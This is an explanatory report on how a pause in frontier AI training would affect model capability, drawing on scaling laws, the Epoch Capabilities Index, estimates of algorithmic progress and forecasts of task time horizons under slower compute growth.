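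These results depend on forecasters' assumptions about how much AI speeds up research, and Lifland says his projections for waiting periods are highly uncertain. The results are consistent with Amodei's statement that six weeks is a very substantial delay, because he was comparing it with one American developer's lead over another, which is rarely more than a few months. A delay can put a company behind its competitors and still hardly change when someone develops a dangerous model.

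Lifland would go much further and pause AI research and development as soon as possible, using the time to negotiate an international slowdown with China. annawang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, prefers a waiting period that lets training continue, partly because delaying a run creates an "algorithmic overhang": researchers keep finding better training methods, and the postponed run can use all of them at once. Stopping research as well as training would also limit this kind of overhang.

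## How much more capable would the larger run make a model?

After a one-year pause in which chip sales kept growing, a training run 2.5 times as large as the last one would probably make a model only modestly more capable. The extra compute would add about 4 points on the main index of general AI capability, while the leading models have gained about 14 points a year since late 2024. Better training methods could add more than the extra chips if researchers kept working on them during the pause.

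### What a larger run does to prediction errors

If a model in pre-training gives the correct next token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln *p*. Researchers average this over a large amount of text, and a lower average is better. Scaling laws relate this loss to the size of the run. A common form is

loss = irreducible loss + *a* / *C*^*α*

where *C* is the training compute in FLOP, *a* is a constant, and *α* determines how quickly the loss falls. No model can get below the irreducible loss, because several different words could often come next.

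*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) used an irreducible loss of 1.9 and measured an *α* of 0.093 for small models. The earlier "Chinchilla" scaling-law study found 0.154 with different text and a different tokenizer.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2.2, which is 0.3 above the irreducible loss. A run 10 times as large, using the same methods, would multiply that 0.3 by 10^−*α*, reducing it to between 0.21 and 0.24. The last column of the table converts each loss into the geometric average of the probabilities the model gives to the correct tokens.

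| Size of the run | Share of the avoidable loss that remains | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | 100% | 2.20 | 11.1% |
| 2.5× | 87–92% | 2.16–2.18 | 11.4–11.5% |
| 10× | 70–81% | 2.11–2.14 | 11.7–12.1% |
| 100× | 49–65% | 2.05–2.10 | 12.3–12.9% |

Even a perfect predictor would only reach 15%. Each tenfold increase in compute closes the same fraction of the remaining gap to that limit, so each such improvement takes 10 times as much compute as the one before.

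The formula also assumes that the developer has enough new text. Nesov's *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* considers a 2028 run with 15 times as many FLOP as the largest runs of 2026. A more efficient model design would raise the effective increase to 30 times, but the run would need 4.5 times as much data as it would have. Nesov guesses that this shortage might reduce the effective increase to about 20 times.

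### Why a lower loss isn't the same as more ability

Loss is an average over all kinds of text, most of which has little to do with any particular skill. So a model can get much better at predicting the few tokens that determine whether a proof is correct while its average loss hardly changes.

Small improvements can also add up over a long task. If a task has 100 steps that must all be done correctly, a model that gets each step right 97% of the time will finish only 5% of its attempts. At 99% per step it will finish 37%, and at 99.9% it will finish 90%. On a task with two steps, the same improvements would only raise the success rate from 94% to 99.8%. We therefore can't predict from the loss alone which tasks a larger run would make possible.

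Training after pre-training also complicates this, because it can greatly improve a model's answers without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Denain (2025) showed in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* that scores on two benchmarks rise with training compute. But he also found that newer models beat older ones trained with the same amount of compute.

### Measuring general capability

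Single benchmarks are a poor way to follow progress over several years, because new models soon get nearly everything right. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, using a method from educational testing that can compare students who took different exams. Epoch AI assumes that

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−slope × (capability − difficulty)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. The slope describes how quickly scores rise around that point as capability increases. A program finds the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known results, along with a 90% range for each. The scale is arbitrary, so Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150.

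A five-point gain can raise scores by quite different amounts on different tests. Going from 145 to 150 raises a model's expected score from 49% to 59% on WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

The index uses no information about training compute, so researchers can check whether the two are related without having assumed it. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, which introduced the method, used the formula

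capability = *k* × ln(training FLOP) + *b*

where *b* stands for the quality of the training methods and data. To find *k*, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama, since each generation used the same methods and data. The average was 0.168, and the three values ranged from 0.12 to 0.20. Their scale was different from today's index, but the two anchor models show that one of their units equals about 24 ECI points. A run 10 times as large would therefore add about 9 points (7 to 11), and one 100 times as large about 18. The 2.5-fold jump after a one-year pause would add about 4.

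The current scores give similar results. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter and 405-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so the larger one took about 50 times as much compute. It scores 129 and the smaller one 115, a gain of 14 points, or 8 for each tenfold increase in compute. Most of the gain came between 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which could mean that returns diminish or that the largest model needed more text than the others to make full use of its size.

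The largest Llama run used about 1/50 as many FLOP as the largest runs of late 2026 probably did, so applying *k* to current models is a long extrapolation. Equal steps on the index also may not be equal improvements. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the modeling assumptions determine the size of each step. Going from 170 to 174 need not be as large an improvement as going from 130 to 134. A single number also doesn't show what each model is better or worse at. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on coding than their overall capability predicted, and worse on a test with images.

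### GPT-4.5 and what came after

OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is the best-known case of a very large training run that produced a modest gain. It used 10 times as much pre-training compute as GPT-4, according to *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, but Transformer reported at the time that many people found it disappointing.

GPT-4.5 scores 138, compared with 126 for GPT-4. The formula predicts about 9 points from the extra compute alone, so the 11-point gain was roughly what a run of that size should have produced. *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting* reached the same conclusion by extrapolating from eight Llama 3 models. But nearly two years had passed between the releases. If training methods had improved at the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, and GPT-4.5 had benefited fully, the total gain would have been about 23 points. (The 90% range for GPT-4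 runs from 121 to 130, so the true gain could be several points larger or smaller.)

The main improvements of that period were most likely in a kind of training that GPT-4.5 didn't have, in which developers use reinforcement learning to train a model to work through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI's o1, one of the first of these reasoning models, came out two months before GPT-4.5 and scores 143. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and scores 12 points higher than GPT-4.5, despite its smaller training run. GPT-5 also narrowly beats Grok 4, which came out a month earlier and used about five times as much compute.

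The best score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with 6 points a year before them, according to Epoch AI. Its *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found a similar speed-up in three of four measures. The exception was an index based on WeirdML, which allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools. Progress may have been fastest on tasks that developers train for.

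Large runs have since returned. OpenAI said it trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, its largest training run yet, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). If those were GB200s running together for 100 days at 35% utilization, the run took about 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* scored Astra at 166, four points above OpenAI's July model and almost exactly on the trend for reasoning models.

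Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, later put Astra at 169 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 174, about 6 points above the trend. Neither model's training compute has been disclosed, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gain came from larger runs.

### How fast training methods improve

Researchers usually measure improvements in methods by how much less compute a developer needs to reach the same capability. If methods improve threefold, a run of a given size reaches the same capability as one three times as large using the old methods, so its "effective compute" has tripled. This is usually called algorithmic progress, though much of it comes from better data.

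*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. Other researchers have estimated algorithmic progress from benchmark scores, the length of tasks a model can do, or the price of using it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, and attributed about threefold of this to better algorithms. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) used the length of software tasks models can do and estimated algorithmic progress at 3.5-fold a year.

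The table also includes two estimates from controlled experiments, one by Gundlach and colleagues and one from *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, an article published in September 2026.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012–2023 | about 3× | 1.8–5× |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Benchmark scores of leading models | 6× | 1–50× |
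| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 3.5× | 2–37× |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Known pre-training innovations, 2012–2023 | 2.1× | Not given |
| *Pretraining progress is mostly data* | Small models, 2019–2025 | 1.6× | 1.5–1.65× |
| Epoch AI | Best guess for all training, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

The last estimate is from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, which gives reasons for the wide ranges. Few models have both known training compute and comparable test scores. Some developers also have better methods than others, so a newer model doesn't always represent the typical methods of its year. There is almost no public data on post-training compute. Amodei's guess for 2025, quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, was about 4×. There is good evidence for a gain of several times a year, but not for any particular number.

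### How much of this progress depends on scale?

Some methods help more in large runs than in small ones. If these methods account for most of the measured progress, researchers would make much less progress in a year without larger runs.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training small models with and without various innovations. Changes such as better optimizers and ways of normalizing numbers had roughly the same effect at every size, and together they cut the compute needed by less than a factor of 10. But the advantage of the Transformer, the design behind current language models, over LSTMs, an older kind of network, grew with scale. The Transformer needed 8 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extrapolating to the larger runs of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350-fold.

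The other change whose benefit grew with scale was the Chinchilla rule for balancing parameters and text. In the paper's reconstruction, methods improved 3,360-fold between 2012 and 2023, and all changes other than these two contributed only 2.6-fold. Methods seem to improve every year when measured against an LSTM simply because runs get larger, though the same series of models could show no progress when measured against a recent Transformer.

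The extrapolation is a weak point, since the largest experiments used less than 10^18 FLOP and the conclusion is about runs more than 10,000 times as large. A small error in the LSTM's scaling exponent would change the result a lot. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* nevertheless considers the paper good evidence that such methods are very important.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data* instead attributes most of the progress to better data. It reports on small models trained with different combinations of yearly model designs and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. Better data reduced the compute needed 12-fold, while better designs reduced it only 3.7-fold. The paper suggests that careful filtering may matter less for large models, which can also learn from mediocre text, and that the main benefit of better designs may have been to make large runs possible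 at all. The training runs stopped at 10^19 FLOP, so they can't settle what happens at the frontier either.

Neither study covers reinforcement learning, where recent progress has been fastest. GPT-5's results show that developers can make large gains without larger runs. For pre-training, though, Gundlach and colleagues' results give good reason to expect smaller yearly gains than usual if run sizes stopped growing.

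### Combining better methods with more chips

Gains made during a pause would multiply the effect of the first run after it:

jump in effective compute = post-pause jump × improvement in methods

The table applies this to a one-year pause with growing chip sales and converts the result to ECI points with the average *k*.

| What happens during the year | Run size | Methods | Effective compute | ECI points |
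|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause, all research stops | 2.5× | 1× | 2.5× | 4 |
| Pause, research continues but gains little without larger runs | 2.5× | 2× | 5× | 6 |
| Pause, methods improve as usual | 2.5× | 6× | 15× | 11 |
| No pause | 5× | 6× | 30× | 14 |

The bottom row matches the recent trend of 14 points a year, but this is weak evidence that the table is accurate, because Ho and colleagues calculated the 6× from an earlier version of the same trend. The differences between the rows are more useful. If research continued at full speed, developers would end the year about 3 points behind where they would have been without a pause, which is less than three months of progress at the recent rate. If all research stopped, they would be about 10 points behind.

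The result in the third row depends little on *k*. If *k* is lower, extra chips add less capability, but better methods must explain more of past progress. The gain is between 10 and 12 points for any of the three Llama values, not counting statistical error in the trend.

These points might not all arrive at once. If a pause covered only pre-training, developers could keep improving their existing models with reinforcement learning, and part of the progress would appear before the pause ended. If the pause also covered post-training but not small experiments, discoveries from those experiments would build up as an algorithmic overhang for the first run after the pause.

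Stopping experiments would reduce the jump because researchers can't judge many ideas without testing them. According to Epoch AI, one of the people who helped pre-train GPT-4.5 has said that many improvements look good at small scale but not at large scale. A limit on experiment size could therefore slow progress even if the number of experiments didn't fall. During a halt on experiments, researchers could still develop theory, write software and prepare data, so the total would probably fall between the first two rows.

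### Other ways to use the same chips

One giant run is often a poor use of a large stock of chips because its benefit grows only with the logarithm of its size. If a developer raised the share of its chips in one run from 30% to 80%, the model would gain about 4 points. Better methods add about 7 points a year at the rate that Ho and colleagues estimated, so stopping all research for 100 days to free up chips would lose about 2 points. The gain is larger than the loss, but it would last only until the next model unless the developer paused research again, while the lost research would set back every later model.

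A larger model also takes more compute to use. A run with 10 times as many FLOP usually produces a model about 3.2 times as large, which needs about 3.2 times as much arithmetic to generate each token. Every customer request and every attempt in reinforcement learning requires this extra arithmetic.

Reinforcement learning has recently improved models more than larger pre-training runs have. Epoch AI reports that early reasoning models gained as much on some science and math tests as they would have from a roughly 10-fold increase in compute. Part of that gain may be a one-time effect of a new technique, and the supply of good tasks limits further progress.

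Developers can also have a finished model generate more tokens before it answers. Scores on hard problems tend to rise with the logarithm of the number of tokens, so returns diminish here too. But developers can limit the extra compute to the problems that need it, and they don't have to wait months for a new model.

Running a model takes about a third as many operations per token as training it, so the FLOP used to train a model on 200 trillion tokens would be enough for the finished model to process 600 trillion. At 50 tokens per second each, about 1.4 million copies could run for 100 days. In practice the number of copies would be several times smaller, because memory limits inference more than arithmetic does.

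Those copies could do AI research, and there is already some evidence that AI helps with such work. According to Epoch AI, contributors to OpenAI's Codex software completed very demanding pieces of code on about 8% of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2% a year earlier. But a million copies wouldn't do a million times as much research as one. Trammell argues in a July 2026 report for Epoch AI that progress may be limited by how well people or machines can divide the work, coordinate it and combine the results. The copies would also need chips for their experiments.

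A ban on frontier training runs would still allow most of these other uses. More chips and better inference software would make AI more useful during the ban, even if nobody trained a larger model.

### Forecasts with slower compute growth

Whitfill and colleagues give the most direct forecast of the effects of slower growth in compute. They use a measure from the research group METR called the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Between 2019 and 2025, the time horizon doubled about every seven months.

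Their model makes two main assumptions. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. With growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale, this gives

growth in time horizon = 0.454 × (growth in training compute + improvement in methods)

In the long run, methods improve in proportion to the growth in compute for experiments. If all compute for research and training grew half as fast, the time horizon would also grow half as fast. In a version of the model where progress depends partly on the number of researchers, halving compute growth while the number of researchers keeps growing reduces growth in the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

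The exponent of 0.454 is an estimate based on different sizes of Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. It implies that, with the same methods, a run 10 times as large would make the time horizon 2.8 times as long, and a run 2.5 times as large would make it 1.5 times as long.

The paper then uses OpenAI's spending projections from 2025, in which compute grows at about the historical rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. In this scenario, AI can first do tasks that take a person a month, with 50% reliability, in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. The delays are longer for longer tasks because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins. If returns to compute diminish, as the results for the largest models weakly suggest, the delays grow further, from two years to seven for one-week tasks.

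The model also gives a rough estimate of how a pause in compute growth would affect the time horizon. Freezing the size of training runs while experiment compute kept growing would cut the time horizon's growth by about half, based on a published estimate that methods improve 0.95 times as fast as experiment compute grows. Freezing both would eventually stop the growth. These results assume that researchers, human or AI, can't make up for the missing compute. That assumption excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI improves its own methods faster and faster on the same chips.

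Results from 2026 cast doubt on the steady link between compute and time horizons. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026) reports that the time horizon now doubles about every 3.6 months, and the website Globaia gives four months. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, so doubling every seven months would have brought it to about 7 hours by November 2026. The best public models have reached time horizons of up to 27 hours, although METR now uses new, harder tasks.

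Compute growth doesn't seem to explain the speed-up in capability. Judging by OpenAI's total compute supply and spending, its compute for research and training grew roughly two- to threefold in 2025, no faster than before. The shift to reasoning models is one likely cause, and AI's growing role in research may be another. The speed-up could also be smaller than it looks. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* points out that the ECI and time horizons could share measurement errors, so their agreement is weaker evidence of a speed-up than it seems.

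Ho and colleagues' simpler forecast, which extended the capability trend without modeling compute, was also too low. Converted to today's index, it implied a best score of about 167 in November 2026, but Fable 5.2 reached 174.

These results make it less likely that a freeze on compute would quickly stop progress. But they don't show that compute no longer matters, because every leading developer's supply was still growing fast in 2026. The slowdown that Whitfill and colleagues modeled begins around 2028, so no one has yet seen how AI progress would respond to such a slowdown.
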